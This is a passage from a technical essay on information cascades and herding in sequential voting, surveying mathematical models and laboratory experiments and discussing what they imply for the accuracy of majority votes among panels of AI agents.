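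With q = 0.7 and s = 0.7, a group of 47 has an effective size of about 13. Its majority is right about 94% of the time, whereas a majority of 47 independent voters would be right more than 99% of the time. Part of the loss occurs because only about 24 of the 47 make up their own minds. The further drop from 24 to 13 comes from unequal influence. Sekiguchi and Ohtsuki trace each copied vote back to the independent voter who originated it. At s = 0.7, the earliest independent voter accounts for an average of 3.3 votes, including its own, and the last one accounts for only its own. A simple majority therefore gives some opinions more than three times the weight of others, although all the voters are equally competent.

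### Responses between the two extremes

Real agents may respond more sharply than in proportion but less sharply than a majority follower. Hisakado and Mori (2012), in *Two kinds of Phase transitions in a Voting model*, cover the range in between by letting a copier vote correctly with probability

$$\tfrac12\left[1+\tanh \lambda\left(Z-\tfrac12\right)\right]$$

where λ sets how steep the response is. A very large λ gives a majority follower. With λ = 4, a copier goes along with a 60% majority 69% of the time and with a 75% majority 88% of the time.

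Solving F(Z) = Z with λ = 4 and q = 0.7 gives a threshold of about p = 0.75, above which a lasting wrong majority is possible, compared with 0.286 for majority followers. When a wrong majority does last at p = 0.8, about 79% of the votes are wrong. With the response that Hisakado and Mori fitted to their own experiments with people, the threshold is higher still, at 0.93.

When independents are no better than chance, two outcomes exist only if pλ is greater than 2. Above that threshold, the probability of a vote for an answer rises faster than that answer's share of the tally near an even split, so a lead for either side grows instead of fading. Accurate independents raise the threshold because they keep pulling the share towards the correct answer.

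So the figures for majority followers are close to a worst case for a given copying share. They apply when agents are known to follow even a narrow lead. If agents hesitate over narrow leads, the formula for W/(W + R) will overstate the danger, because it keeps a and b constant regardless of the size of the lead.

### Seeing only the last few votes

So far, every agent has seen the whole tally. Suppose instead that each agent sees only the last r votes, as when its context holds only the most recent log entries.

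There is no threshold when r = 1 or r = 2. With r = 1, a follower repeats the previous vote, which is another way of copying one earlier voter. With r = 2, a follower joins the two visible votes if they agree and tosses a coin if they differ, so its chance of voting for an answer equals that answer's share of the two votes. In both cases the long-run share of correct votes is q, so followers neither raise nor lower accuracy in the long run.

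When r is 3 or more, a follower can outvote a visible dissenter. Hisakado and Mori concluded in 2011 that a threshold then appears, based on simulations and an approximation that ignores the order of the votes. In the simulations with q = 0.6, the average share of correct votes was highest when agents saw the last 21 votes, and lower when they saw all of them.

*Information cascade, Kirman's ant colony model, and kinetic Ising model* (Hisakado and Mori, 2014) corrected the conclusion about the threshold. No threshold exists for any fixed r, because the group never locks in. If agents see the last five votes and all five are wrong, a short run of independents who vote correctly can give the right answer three of the five visible votes, and the followers then switch sides. The chance of such a run stays the same however long the vote has gone on. When agents see the whole tally, a lead for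 the wrong answer keeps growing, and the chance of overturning it soon becomes negligible.

With a fixed view, then, the group swings back and forth between stretches of mostly right and mostly wrong votes. When copying is heavy, the ratio of the time it spends on the right side to the time it spends on the wrong side is roughly

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{(r+1)/2}$$

At q = 0.7, this ratio is 2.3 to 1 for r = 1, about 13 to 1 for r = 5 and about 160 to 1 for r = 11. A larger r makes the right side more dominant, but the length of each stretch also grows exponentially with r. The best r therefore depends on the total number of votes. A group whose agents see the last 101 votes would do very well if it voted long enough, but with half its votes copied and q = 0.6, it may need on the order of a million votes to leave a wrong stretch.

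The 2014 simulations with q = 0.6 and p = 0.5 show how slow this is. The highest possible share of correct votes is 80%. Groups that saw the whole tally averaged about 60% after the first hundred votes and stayed there. Groups that saw the last five votes levelled off at about 65% after about 200 votes. Groups that saw the last 51 reached 80%, but only after about 100,000 votes. Hisakado and Mori also tried increasing the number of visible votes in proportion to the logarithm of the number cast. The average then rose smoothly to 80%, and up to about 100,000 votes it was higher than in groups that always saw the last 51.

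These figures are averages over many runs, for numbers of votes that few panels of agents will reach. With a few hundred votes, narrowing the view in this example gains around five percentage points. Proportional copiers gain nothing in the long run from a narrower or wider view, since their share of correct votes approaches q whatever the width.

Something similar happens when agents discuss a question over several rounds. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models such discussions. In its model, a team in which almost everyone starts out wrong can recover only if agents hide their disagreement with the visible majority less often than a critical rate. There is no critical rate when each agent sees only one other agent.

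### Copying on top of shared errors

The calculations so far assume that every question is equally hard. In the 80/20 example from the previous section, agents are right with probability 0.85 on ordinary questions and 0.10 on misleading ones, which still averages 0.7. Agents copy each other within one question at a time, so the threshold and the chance of a wrong majority have to be calculated for each type of question and then averaged, rather than calculated from 0.7.

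On ordinary questions, the threshold for p is 1 − 1/1.7, or 0.41. On misleading questions, a blind majority is already wrong, so the calculation is about whether a lucky lead for the right answer can last. It can last only if p + (1 − p) × 0.10 is above one half, which means p must be above 0.44. The results below are for very large groups whose agents use their own judgement at ties.

| Copying share p | Wrong majority on ordinary questions | Wrong majority on misleading questions | Wrong majority overall |
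|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blind vote) | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 98% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 92% | 28% |

The added errors fall on the ordinary questions, which a blind vote would have got right. At p = 0.8, they add about 10 percentage points to the overall error rate. A small gain on the misleading questions offsets one to two points of this. On 8% of those questions, an early right answer happens to take the lead and the followers keep it there. This gain is luck and can't be relied on, because copying preserves an early lead whether the answer is right or wrong.

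At p = 0.5, the right answer wins on only 2% of misleading questions, and copying mainly removes dissent. Among fifty agents voting blind, about five would typically vote against the wrong answer. When half the votes are copied and the wrong answer leads, only two or three do, and at p = 0.8 about one does. The group usually reaches the same verdict as it would voting blind, but the tally gives less sign of a mistake.

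Using the average accuracy would have been misleading at moderate levels of copying. With p = 0.35, the formula for q = 0.7 gives a 9% chance of a lasting wrong majority. Calculating separately for each type of question shows that copying adds no lasting errors, since 0.35 is below the threshold for ordinary questions. The group is still wrong 20% of the time, entirely because of its shared errors.

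With heavy copying, the two kinds of group have similar error rates. At p = 0.8 both are wrong 28% of the time, although in a blind vote the group without shared errors is almost never wrong and the 80/20 group is wrong 20% of the time. Both rates approach 30% as p approaches 1, because the outcome then depends on the first voter, who is right 70% of the time. Copying therefore reduces accuracy most in groups whose blind votes would have been most reliable, and reducing shared errors barely improves accuracy in a group whose members nearly always follow the tally.

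## Calculating the outcome when agents treat earlier votes as evidence

A majority follower copies out of habit, but an agent may also copy because earlier votes are evidence about the answer. It may do so even if it has no wish to conform and nobody punishes dissent. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the example of a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper. Referees judge papers imperfectly, so the earlier rejection makes it more likely that the paper is weak and gives the new referee a reason to reject it too.

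Abhijit Banerjee reached the same conclusion in 1992 with a different model. As Bikhchandani and colleagues describe it in their 2021 survey, agents try to pick the one correct number between 0 and 1 and earn nothing for a near miss. Some agents get a tip, but they can't tell whether it is exactly right or pure noise. An agent that sees an earlier choice therefore does better to copy it exactly than to adjust it slightly, and the group may settle on a wrong number.

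### How a lead of two starts a cascade

In the yes/no version, suppose that agents vote one at a time and that both answers are equally likely at first. Each agent has one piece of private evidence, which favours the correct answer with probability q = 0.7. The agents share no errors, so their evidence is independent. Each agent sees all earlier votes but not the evidence behind them, and votes for the answer that is more likely to be correct given those votes and its own evidence.

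The first agent has only its own evidence and votes for the answer it favours, say yes. The second agent can infer the first agent's evidence from this vote. If its own evidence also favours yes, it votes yes. If its evidence favours no, the two pieces cancel out and both answers are equally likely. Suppose for now that an agent facing such a tie follows its own evidence.

Two yes votes then mean two pieces of evidence for yes, so yes is correct with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%. If the third agent's evidence favours no, it cancels only one of the two, and yes is still correct with probability 70%. The third agent should therefore vote yes whatever its own evidence. The fourth agent knows this, so it learns nothing from the third vote and faces the same choice. Every later agent does too, so an information cascade begins with the third vote.

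If the first two votes differ, they cancel out, and the third agent is in the same position as the first. The cascade therefore starts when the lead first reaches two. *Social Learning of Ranking* (Haddadan and Gao, 2026) explains that an agent that sees a lead of three or more realises that the latest votes were copies and ignores them. That still leaves a lead of two, so the agent copies as well.

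Two successive agents have conflicting evidence with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so a cascade starts after 3.4 votes on average. After ten votes, agents are still using their own evidence in only about 1.3% of groups.

### How often a cascade is wrong

The first two votes are both correct with probability q² and both wrong with probability (1 − q)². Otherwise the process starts again. The chance of a wrong cascade is therefore

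$$\frac{(1-q)^2}{q^2+(1-q)^2}$$

which is 0.09/0.58, or 15.5%, for q = 0.7.

In the 1992 model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, agents instead toss a fair coin when the evidence is tied. A second yes vote may then come from an agent whose own evidence favoured no, but two agreeing votes are still enough to start a cascade. The first two votes are both wrong with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195 and both right with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595, so the chance of a wrong cascade is 0.195/0.79, or 24.7%.

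| Blind accuracy q | Wrong cascade if agents use their own evidence at a tie | Wrong cascade if they toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30.8% | 36.8% |
| 0.7 | 15.5% | 24.7% |
| 0.8 | 5.9% | 14.3% |
| 0.9 | 1.2% | 6.0% |

Wu, Poojary and Berry (2025) found in *Observational Learning with a Budget* that the lower figures depend on exact ties. Suppose the agents' evidence is right 70% of the time when the correct answer is yes and 71% of the time when it is no. Evidence for yes is then slightly stronger than evidence for no. If the first agent votes yes, a second agent with evidence for no now leans towards yes instead of being tied, so copying starts after a single vote. Under their formula, the chance of a wrong cascade rises from 15.5% to about 24%, even though the agents have better evidence. The group remains worse off for every value of the accuracy when the answer is no between 70%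 and 80%.

If the first agent is slightly more accurate than the others, and they know it, they all copy it and the group is wrong about 30% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider a second agent that is slightly overconfident in its own evidence and so never tosses a coin to break a tie. Its vote then reveals its evidence, which reduces the chance of a wrong cascade from 24.7% to 19.4%. Exact ties are probably rare among real agents, so the coin-toss figures seem the safer default unless agents are known to favour their own evidence.

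Shared errors raise these figures. In the 80/20 example, where accuracy is 0.85 on ordinary questions and 0.10 on misleading ones, the first formula gives wrong-cascade rates of 3% and 99%, respectively. Overall, the group is wrong 22% of the time, compared with 20% for a very large blind vote.

### What a hundred agreeing votes are worth

If agents follow their own evidence at ties and a hundred of them vote yes, yes is correct with probability 84.5%. This is the same probability as after two independent yes votes, because the other 98 agents would have voted yes whatever their evidence.

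A tally of 48 to 2 is equally strong evidence. In this model, it means two pairs of votes split, the next two agents agreed and the remaining forty-four copied them. The odds in favour of the leading answer are (7/3)², or 5.4 to 1. With coin tosses, the leading answer has a 75.3% chance of being correct, only slightly better than one agent's answer.

### Why one new piece of evidence can reverse the vote

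A cascade rests on a lead of two informative votes, however long it lasts. Suppose that after a hundred yes votes, someone shows all the remaining agents a clause in the contract that favours no, and that evidence of this kind is right 70% of the time. The clause cancels one of the two votes. An agent whose own evidence favours no then has equal evidence for each side and votes no, while an agent whose evidence favours yes still votes yes, so the votes are informative again. A majority follower would ignore the clause because it looks only at the tally.

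Later agents switch to a "no" cascade 59% of the time if the "yes" was wrong, but less than 5% of the time if the "yes" was right and the clause misleading. Showing the clause to everyone reduces the probability that later agents end up in a wrong cascade from 15.5% to 10.3%, allowing for the chance that the clause is misleading.

When agents toss coins at ties, even weaker evidence, right only 57% of the time, is enough to make an agent use its own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues also calculated how occasional public evidence affects a sequence of a thousand agents with q = 0.75. The thousandth agent was in a correct cascade 81% of the time without public evidence, 86% with one public release on average, and 98% with ten.

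However, if public evidence arrives before the first vote and is slightly more accurate than each agent's own, the first agent follows it and so does everyone else. The whole group then relies on a single piece of evidence and is wrong about 30% of the time. Once a cascade has started, new public evidence can't make the votes less informative, because they have already stopped adding information.

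A late voter with accurate enough evidence can also break a cascade. According to *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025), an agent uses its own evidence only if the accuracy of that evidence is at least the probability, given the earlier votes, that the leading answer is correct. In the running example, this threshold is 84.5% after a lead of two. The paper studies a planner, such as a recommendation system, that decides how accurate each agent's evidence will be, and shows that the planner can do considerable good or harm without lying or selecting evidence.

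Even a suspicion that the correct answer has changed can end a cascade, for example if the parties may have amended the contract. With q = 0.7 and coin tosses, agents go back to their own evidence only if they think the chance of a change is at least about 10%.

### When stronger evidence corrects the group

The cascade never ends by itself in this model because no agent has evidence strong enough to outweigh a lead of two. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) shows when a group can avoid this problem. If there are two possible answers and all agents want the correct one, the group is certain to settle on it eventually only if private evidence is unbounded. This means an agent always has some chance of holding evidence strong enough to change its mind, however sure the earlier votes have made it. If evidence is bounded, a single agent's evidence can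 only be so strong, and the group may settle on the wrong answer permanently.

Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example of each kind. In both, an agent's evidence is a score s between 0 and 1. In the bounded example, the probability density of the score is ½ + s if the answer is yes and 3/2 − s if it is no, so a score multiplies the odds of yes by (½ + s)/(3/2 − s), which is at most 3. In the unbounded example, the densities are 2s and 2 − 2s, so the multiplier is s/(1 − s), which has no upper limit and is 99 for a score of 0.99.

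In the bounded example, a run of yes votes moves the odds of yes toward 3 to 1 but never past it. Fewer and fewer agents have evidence strong enough to dissent, and dissent eventually stops. The group ends up 75% sure and is wrong a quarter of the time. The survey calls this a limit cascade. It isn't strictly an information cascade, because each agent might still have voted differently.

With the unbounded densities, the odds for the leading answer start at 1 to 1, and each agreeing vote adds exactly 2, so after 49 agreeing votes they are 99 to 1. If the leading answer is wrong, the next agent still has a 2% chance of having strong enough evidence to vote against it. Later agents know that a dissenter must have had very strong evidence, so a single dissent changes the odds from 99 to 1 for the wrong answer to about 2 to 1 for the right one. The chance of a dissent falls slowly enough as agreeing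 votes accumulate that one eventually occurs, so a wrong lead can't last forever.

But a run of wrong votes can last a very long time. Each of these agents alone is right 75% of the time, so in a blind vote each agreeing vote would triple the odds instead of adding 2 to them. The probability that the first n votes are all wrong is roughly 1/(πn), which is 0.6% for fifty votes. With fifty blind votes, it would be practically zero. The probability falls so slowly as n grows that the average wait for the first correct vote is infinite. The survey also covers cases where the average wait is finite. Whether it is finite depends on how common very strong evidence is.

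The theorem is therefore little reassurance to someone with a panel of fifty. The survey also points out that no data could distinguish a group in which very strong evidence is extremely rare from one in which it doesn't exist.

Letting agents act repeatedly doesn't remove this limit on speed. Huang (2024), in work with Omer Tamuz and Philipp Strack, studied rational agents in a network who receive new evidence in every round and see their neighbours' past choices. Their chance of being right approaches 100%, but at a rate with an upper limit that doesn't depend on the network's size.

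### Different aims and different kinds of answer

Smith and Sørensen show that agents that want different things may stop learning from each other's votes, even if those votes stay split forever. Suppose some agents recommend signing the contract if it lets the tenant leave early, and others recommend signing if it doesn't. If nobody can tell which agents are which, the share of recommendations to sign may be the same whether or not the tenant can leave early.

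These differences can matter even more on questions with more than two possible answers. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* says economists usually focus on the strength of evidence alone because they rely on models with only two possible answers.

Allowing agents to answer "unsure" can make the result worse. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, an agent's loss is the squared distance between its answer and the truth, where no is 0 and yes is 1. With q = 0.7 and only these two answers, the long-run average loss is 0.155. If agents can also answer ½, the first agent expects to lose 0.25 by answering ½ and 0.30 by following its evidence. It therefore answers ½ whatever its evidence, and so does everyone after it, which raises the average loss to 0.25. With five evenly spaced answers, the average loss falls below 0.04, because agents can lean towards yes or no without fully committing.

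Splitting a large question into many small ones can limit the harm from wrong cascades. Haddadan and Gao consider agents that rank items by comparing two at a time. Each agent sees the earlier verdicts on the same pair. If each agent's evidence is right 70% of the time, 15.5% of the pairs end in a wrong cascade, and further votes on those pairs don't help. But different pairs depend on different agents' evidence, so the mistakes don't all favour the same items. Combining the verdicts on all pairs can still produce a short list that very probably contains the best items.

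### When agents mistake copies for independent votes

All these calculations assume that agents recognise and discount copied votes. *Naïve herding in rich-information settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) studies agents that assume every earlier vote reflects only that voter's own evidence.

In the yes/no example with q = 0.7, where agents follow their own evidence at ties, this mistake doesn't change any votes. A naive agent also follows a lead of two or more and otherwise uses its own evidence, but its confidence keeps growing with the lead. It is 98.6% sure of the leading answer at a lead of five and 99.98% sure at ten. At twenty, it puts the chance that the leading answer is wrong at about one in 23 million. The actual chance is 15.5% at each of these leads.

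This confidence makes the group much harder to correct. One piece of public evidence as accurate as an agent's own is enough to make rational agents' votes informative again, while naive agents facing a lead of 46 need 45 such pieces, all against the leading answer. *Informational Herding with Model Misspecification* (Bohren, 2014) shows more generally that agents who greatly overestimate how much new information earlier choices contain can keep a wrong answer despite public evidence against it.

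Unbounded evidence doesn't prevent naive agents from settling on the wrong answer either. With the densities 2s and 2 − 2s used earlier, rational agents always recover eventually. But a naive agent thinks that each vote in a wrong answer's lead triples the odds in favor of that answer, so it soon needs extremely strong evidence to dissent. The calculation gives a 15.3% chance that the group settles on the wrong answer permanently.

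More informative answers make things even worse. Suppose each agent reports how likely it thinks yes is to be right, instead of just voting. Rational agents can then work out each other's evidence exactly and eventually become certain of the right answer. A naive third agent adds up the first two reports. The second report already includes the first agent's evidence, so the third agent counts that evidence twice. The fourth agent counts it four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times. The tenth agent therefore gives the first agent's evidence as much weight as all the other evidence combined, including its own.

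If all the agents' evidence is equally strong, a large group reporting in this way is wrong whenever its first agent's evidence is wrong, which happens 30% of the time. The same agents would be wrong only half as often if they just voted yes or no and used their own evidence at ties. Eyster and Rabin point out that because the group becomes almost certain whether it is right or wrong, its members can be worse off than if they had never seen each other's reports. Under the squared-distance scoring above, an agent that reports 70% confidence on its own evidence has an average loss of 0.21, compared with about 0.30 for a late member of the naive group.

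Giving earlier answers a little less weight isn't enough to avoid the mistake. As Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) explain, rational agents should imitate only to a limited extent, and should often do the opposite. Suppose the second and third agents each see the first agent's report but not each other's, and the fourth sees all three. Adding the second and third reports counts the first agent's evidence twice, so the fourth agent has to subtract the first report. If the second and third reports stay the same, a more confident yes from the first agent should make the fourth less inclined to say yes. The fourth agent can make this correction only if it knows which reports each of the others saw.

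## When voting in sequence is no worse than voting at once

The cascades in the previous section start because each agent tries to give the right answer itself. If agents instead care only whether the group's verdict is right, copying can be a mistake, and a sequential vote can be as accurate as a blind one.

### Voting as if one vote decides the result

An agent that cares only about the verdict should vote as if its vote were pivotal, meaning that the verdict depends on it, because otherwise its vote makes no difference.

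In one example, three agents each have evidence that is right 70% of the time, and the majority decides. The first votes yes, and the second has evidence for no. If the second agent cares only about whether its own vote is right, it faces a tie and might as well toss a coin. But if it votes yes, the verdict is yes, and if it votes no, the third agent decides. Its vote therefore matters only if the third agent's evidence also favours no. Two of the three pieces of evidence then favour no, so it should vote no. If all three agents reason like this, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, as in a blind vote. If the second agent tosses a coin at a tie, the figure is 74.2%.

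With five agents, pivotal reasoning can require an agent to vote for the answer it thinks is probably wrong. Suppose the first two agents vote yes and the third has evidence for no. Yes is still 70% likely to be right, so an agent concerned with its own accuracy votes yes. But a third yes would settle the verdict, while a no changes the outcome only if the fourth and fifth agents also vote no. If those two follow their own evidence, their no votes would mean there are three pieces of evidence for no and two for yes, so the third agent should vote no.

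### Why the order need not matter

Dekel and Piccione (2000), in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections*, generalized this reasoning. They consider votes between two options by interchangeable voters, meaning that no voter is known to have better evidence than another. In an equilibrium, no voter can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. They prove that if the blind vote has an equilibrium in which all voters use the same strategy, and that strategy uses their evidence, then it is also an equilibrium when they vote one at a time, in any order.

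In a blind vote among five agents, each agent votes as if the other four are split two to two, because its vote changes the outcome only in that case. In a sequence, the third agent can see the first two votes, but its vote still changes the outcome only if the other four end up split two to two. It learns from the first two votes only which agents are on which side of that split, which doesn't help if all the agents are equally accurate. Later voters know more about the right answer than earlier ones, but the extra knowledge doesn't change how they should vote.

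The argument fails if some agents are known to be more accurate, because it then matters who voted yes. It generally also fails with three or more options, because a vote can then be pivotal in several ways and agents can tell from earlier votes which is likely. Under a unanimity rule, however, the argument holds even if agents differ in accuracy. Dekel and Piccione find that the equilibria are then essentially the same whatever the order, because a vote is pivotal only if everyone else votes yes.

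### Cascades that lose nothing

Some of Dekel and Piccione's equilibria look like cascades. Suppose that five agents need four yes votes to approve something, and that wrong approvals and wrong rejections are equally bad. If all five follow their own evidence, the verdict is right only 74.9% of the time, because the rule blocks too many correct approvals. If three agents follow their evidence and the other two always vote yes, approval needs only two of the three informative votes, and the verdict is right 78.4% of the time.

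If the three informative agents vote first, an observer may see two yes votes and a no, followed by two more yes votes. The last two agents seem to have copied, but they would also have voted yes in a blind vote. Dekel and Piccione show that when evidence simply favours one side or the other, an equilibrium of this kind is the best available whether agents vote in sequence or at once, provided that evidence for yes never makes an agent less likely to vote yes.

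Without that proviso, a sequence can do better than a blind vote. In one of their examples, three agents vote, two yes votes are enough for approval, and approval is right only if all three have favourable evidence. The first agent votes no if its evidence is favourable and yes if it isn't. If the first agent votes yes, the other two vote no, and if it votes no, they follow their own evidence. The group then approves exactly when it should, which no blind vote can achieve. But this works only if all three know that the first agent votes against its evidence.

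### Herding among voters who want the right verdict

The equivalence result shows that agents can vote in sequence without losing accuracy, but they may not do so. *Herding with Collective Preferences* (Ali and Kartik, 2011) identifies another equilibrium, in which agents vote as they would if each cared only about its own answer. In the running example, they follow their own evidence until one side leads by two, and every later agent votes for that side.

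The two results differ because the agents expect different behavior from each other. In the earlier example, the third of five agents has seen two yes votes and has evidence for no. In Dekel and Piccione's equilibrium, it expects the fourth and fifth agents to follow their own evidence, so a no vote might save the group from a mistake. In Ali and Kartik's equilibrium, it expects them to vote yes whatever it does, because they treat a lead of two as decisive and disregard later dissent. The third agent then has no reason to vote no, because its vote can't change the verdict.

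Ali and Kartik prove that an earlier agent never gains by voting against its own evidence to prevent this, provided everyone else votes as described above. Suppose yes leads by one and the next agent also has evidence for yes. A false no would restore the tie and keep later agents using their own evidence, but those agents would treat the false no as real evidence. If the next two agents vote no and the group settles on no, the true evidence is two for each side, so the false vote has gained nothing.

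Herding makes a group of five agents only slightly less accurate. The majority is right 81.9% of the time when the agents vote in sequence, compared with 83.7% in a blind vote. For 51 agents, the figures are 84.5% and over 99%.

In Ali and Kartik's result, agents may care about the verdict, their own votes or the size of the majority, as long as each prefers more votes for the right answer and all agree on how likely yes must be before a yes vote is worthwhile. The accuracy of the evidence must also be common knowledge. Dekel and Piccione's result is less robust to changes in motive. If agents care even slightly about their own votes being right, the third agent in the example has a reason to vote yes whenever its vote is unlikely to change the verdict. Ali and Kartik note that little is known about whether equilibria other than herding exist in such cases.

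### Voting to be on the winning side

Neither model includes agents that want to side with the majority whether or not it is right. *Sequential Voting with Externalities* (Alon, Babaioff and colleagues, 2012) studies voters who each have a favourite but also dislike voting against the winner. There is no correct answer, so earlier votes aren't evidence of one. On average, half the voters favour each option, and voting continues until one option leads by M votes.

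A large M does not necessarily bring in the preferences of many voters. Suppose a voter gets 10 points if it votes for its favourite and the favourite wins, 5 if it votes for the other option and that option wins, and 1 if it votes for its favourite and the favourite loses. Under Alon and colleagues' formula, everyone follows the leader once the lead reaches two, whether M is 10 or 10,000.

This happens because no voter wants to oppose an option that is one vote from winning. A lead of M − 1 is therefore as good as a win, a lead of M − 2 is nearly as good, and the same reasoning applies to smaller leads. It stops applying when a voter's favourite still has enough chance of winning to justify the risk of opposing the leader. With these points, a voter whose favourite is one behind can restore a tie and expect 5.5 points, compared with 5 for joining the other side. If its favourite is two behind,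 it can expect only 3.25 points from opposing the leader, so it does better by joining the other side.

Hiding the tally doesn't always help such voters. Suppose three of them care almost entirely about being on the winning side, and each favours option B with probability 0.6. In a blind vote, they can coordinate only on the option that is more popular in general. If their incentives rule out voting sincerely, the best equilibrium that Alon and colleagues find is for everyone to vote for B, which matches the true majority preference 64.8% of the time. In a sequential vote, everyone follows the first voter, who is sincere, and the result matches 76% of the time. The range of cases in which sequential voting does better shrinks to nothing as the group grows.

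### Juries in the laboratory

Experiments can show which of these patterns people follow. In *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts*, Anderson, Holt and colleagues (2022) put students into groups of twelve. A die roll chose one of two cups, and each student privately saw one marble drawn from it, which indicated the right cup with probability 0.75. The instructions didn't mention juries, but one cup stood for guilt and the other for innocence. Each student earned $4 for a correct group verdict, $2 for a wrong acquittal and nothing for a wrong conviction. Six groups voted blind and ten voted in sequence. Every group played ten rounds in which conviction needed all twelve votes and another ten in which it needed only ten votes.

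With the ten-vote rule, 75 of 100 sequential verdicts were correct, compared with 30 of 60 blind ones. With unanimity, 61 of 100 sequential verdicts and 39 of 60 blind ones were correct. The blind juries acquitted everyone under unanimity, so their slightly higher score reflects how many defendants the die happened to make innocent. The counts that Anderson and colleagues report allow a fairer comparison, which gives guilty and innocent cases equal weight.

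| Rule and procedure | Guilty convicted | Innocent acquitted | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, blind | 0 of 21 | 39 of 39 | 50% |
| Unanimity, sequential | 17 of 52 | 44 of 48 | 62% |
| Ten of twelve, blind | 2 of 32 | 28 of 28 | 53% |
| Ten of twelve, sequential | 36 of 54 | 39 of 46 | 76% |

Sequential juries did better under both rules, although they also made all 11 of the wrong convictions. Much of their advantage comes from the high number of votes needed to convict. Under the ten-vote rule, twelve blind jurors who followed their own marbles would convict only 39% of the guilty. If seven votes were enough, they would reach the right verdict about 97% of the time, far more often than any group in the experiment. Seeing earlier guilty votes helped sequential juries reach a threshold that blind juries would often miss, so the result doesn't show that voting in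 sequence beats a blind simple majority.

The students' votes didn't fit the equivalence result. Under unanimity, pivotal reasoning predicts that 72% of jurors with innocent evidence will vote guilty, but 19% did in blind votes and 56% did in sequential votes. Jurors voting in sequence were also more likely to vote guilty the more guilty votes they had seen, even after controlling for their own evidence. They seem to have learned from earlier votes, as in a cascade, but under the ten-vote rule they followed earlier votes that outweighed their own marble only about half the time.

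An earlier comparison found no such advantage for voting in sequence. Ali, Goeree and colleagues (2008) studied juries of three and six under unanimity, with evidence that was right about 70% of the time. Among juries of six whose members changed every round, those voting in sequence convicted 38% of the guilty and acquitted 87% of the innocent, while those voting blind convicted 27% and acquitted 97%. The average of the two rates was about 62% either way. In juries of three, the average was slightly lower when members voted in sequence. For juries whose members changed every round, the blind votes were held at Caltech in 1997 and the sequential ones at UCLA in 2007, so small differences between them mean little.

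### What to reward agents for

The models imply that the same agents with the same evidence will vote differently depending on their goals. The table uses the running example with a simple majority. The second column shows how the third agent votes when it has seen two yes votes but has evidence for no.

| What each agent aims for | Third agent's vote | Five agents are right | 51 agents are right |
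|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answer being right | yes | 81.9% | 84.5% |
| Agreeing with the others | yes | 70% | 70% |
| The group being right, if it expects others to follow their own evidence | no | 83.7% | over 99% |

The second row assumes that the first agent follows its own evidence, because it has no earlier votes to agree with. In *Information Cascades* (2001), Hung and Plott ran the same task under different reward schemes. According to Anderson and colleagues' summary, people gave earlier votes more weight when the scheme rewarded conformity.

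Someone who will use only the group's verdict should therefore not score agents on agreement, or on individual accuracy alone. Rewarding the group's accuracy is better but may not be enough, because agents with that goal can still herd in equilibrium. It is safer to tell each agent to report what its own evidence favours, even against the tally. A simple majority rule suits this instruction when wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting are equally bad. If the rule requires many more yes votes than a majority, honest reporting produces too many rejections, and agents that consider when their vote would decide the outcome will stop reporting their evidence.

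None of these experiments involved AI agents, so they don't show which aim LLM agents pursue. The logs of failed multi-agent runs described in the first section include many cases of agents agreeing because others did or treating the consensus as evidence. Agents could do this because they want to agree or because they are trying to be accurate. Assuming that LLM agents use pivotal reasoning would be unwise, since students with money at stake showed so little of it in blind votes.

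A direct test is to keep the evidence and the visible votes fixed and change the voting rule. Suppose the third of five agents has seen two yes votes, has evidence for no, and knows that the others follow their own evidence. If it considers only the cases where its vote would decide the outcome, it should vote no if yes needs three votes to pass and yes if it needs four. An agent that cares only about whether its own vote is correct should vote yes both times.

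## How often people who see earlier answers end with a wrong majority

How often a group settles on the wrong answer in practice depends on how readily its members copy earlier answers. Experimenters have measured this in people since the 1990s, mostly with colored balls or quiz questions, because the experimenters then know the right answer.

### Short sequences with colored balls

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the simplest cascade model experimentally. They randomly chose one of two urns with different mixes of colored balls. Each participant privately saw one ball drawn from the chosen urn, then publicly guessed which urn it was, for money. Participants guessed one after another, with six guesses in each sequence. A ball's color indicated the correct urn two times in three.

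People did copy earlier answers. *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2007) reports that 64% of the 45 sequences contained a cascade that lasted to the end, and that in 27% at least one person broke a cascade. We calculate that if all six people in each sequence had named the urn their own ball favored, such unbroken runs would appear in at most 29% of sequences.

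But participants copied less than the model predicts. More than a quarter of those whose ball contradicted a cascade guessed against the cascade. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested in a separate experiment whether people were updating on the evidence, and found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained the choices much better than updating did.

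### Longer sequences, where cascades break

Six guesses leave little time for a cascade to break and a new one to form. Goeree and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 people at Caltech and UCLA, with balls that pointed to the right answer either 5/9 or 2/3 of the time. According to the cascade model, nearly all of these sequences should end in an unbroken cascade. In their 2004 working paper, they report that only 17 of 206 sequences of 20 and 8 of 116 sequences of 40 did. In all the others, someone broke a cascade at least once.

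The people who did so usually had a reason, since 84% of them held a ball that contradicted the cascade. Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. Someone who thinks the leading answer is right with probability π votes for it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda(1-2\pi)}}$$

where a larger λ means fewer mistakes. Take λ = 5 as an illustration, with balls that are right 2/3 of the time and a lead of two that people take at face value. A person with a contradicting ball thinks the leading answer is 67% likely and votes against it 16% of the time. A person with a confirming ball thinks it is 89% likely and votes against it only 2% of the time. A dissenting vote is therefore still evidence. Goeree and colleagues prove that in this model every vote carries some information, and that the group's beliefs eventually converge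 on the right answer.

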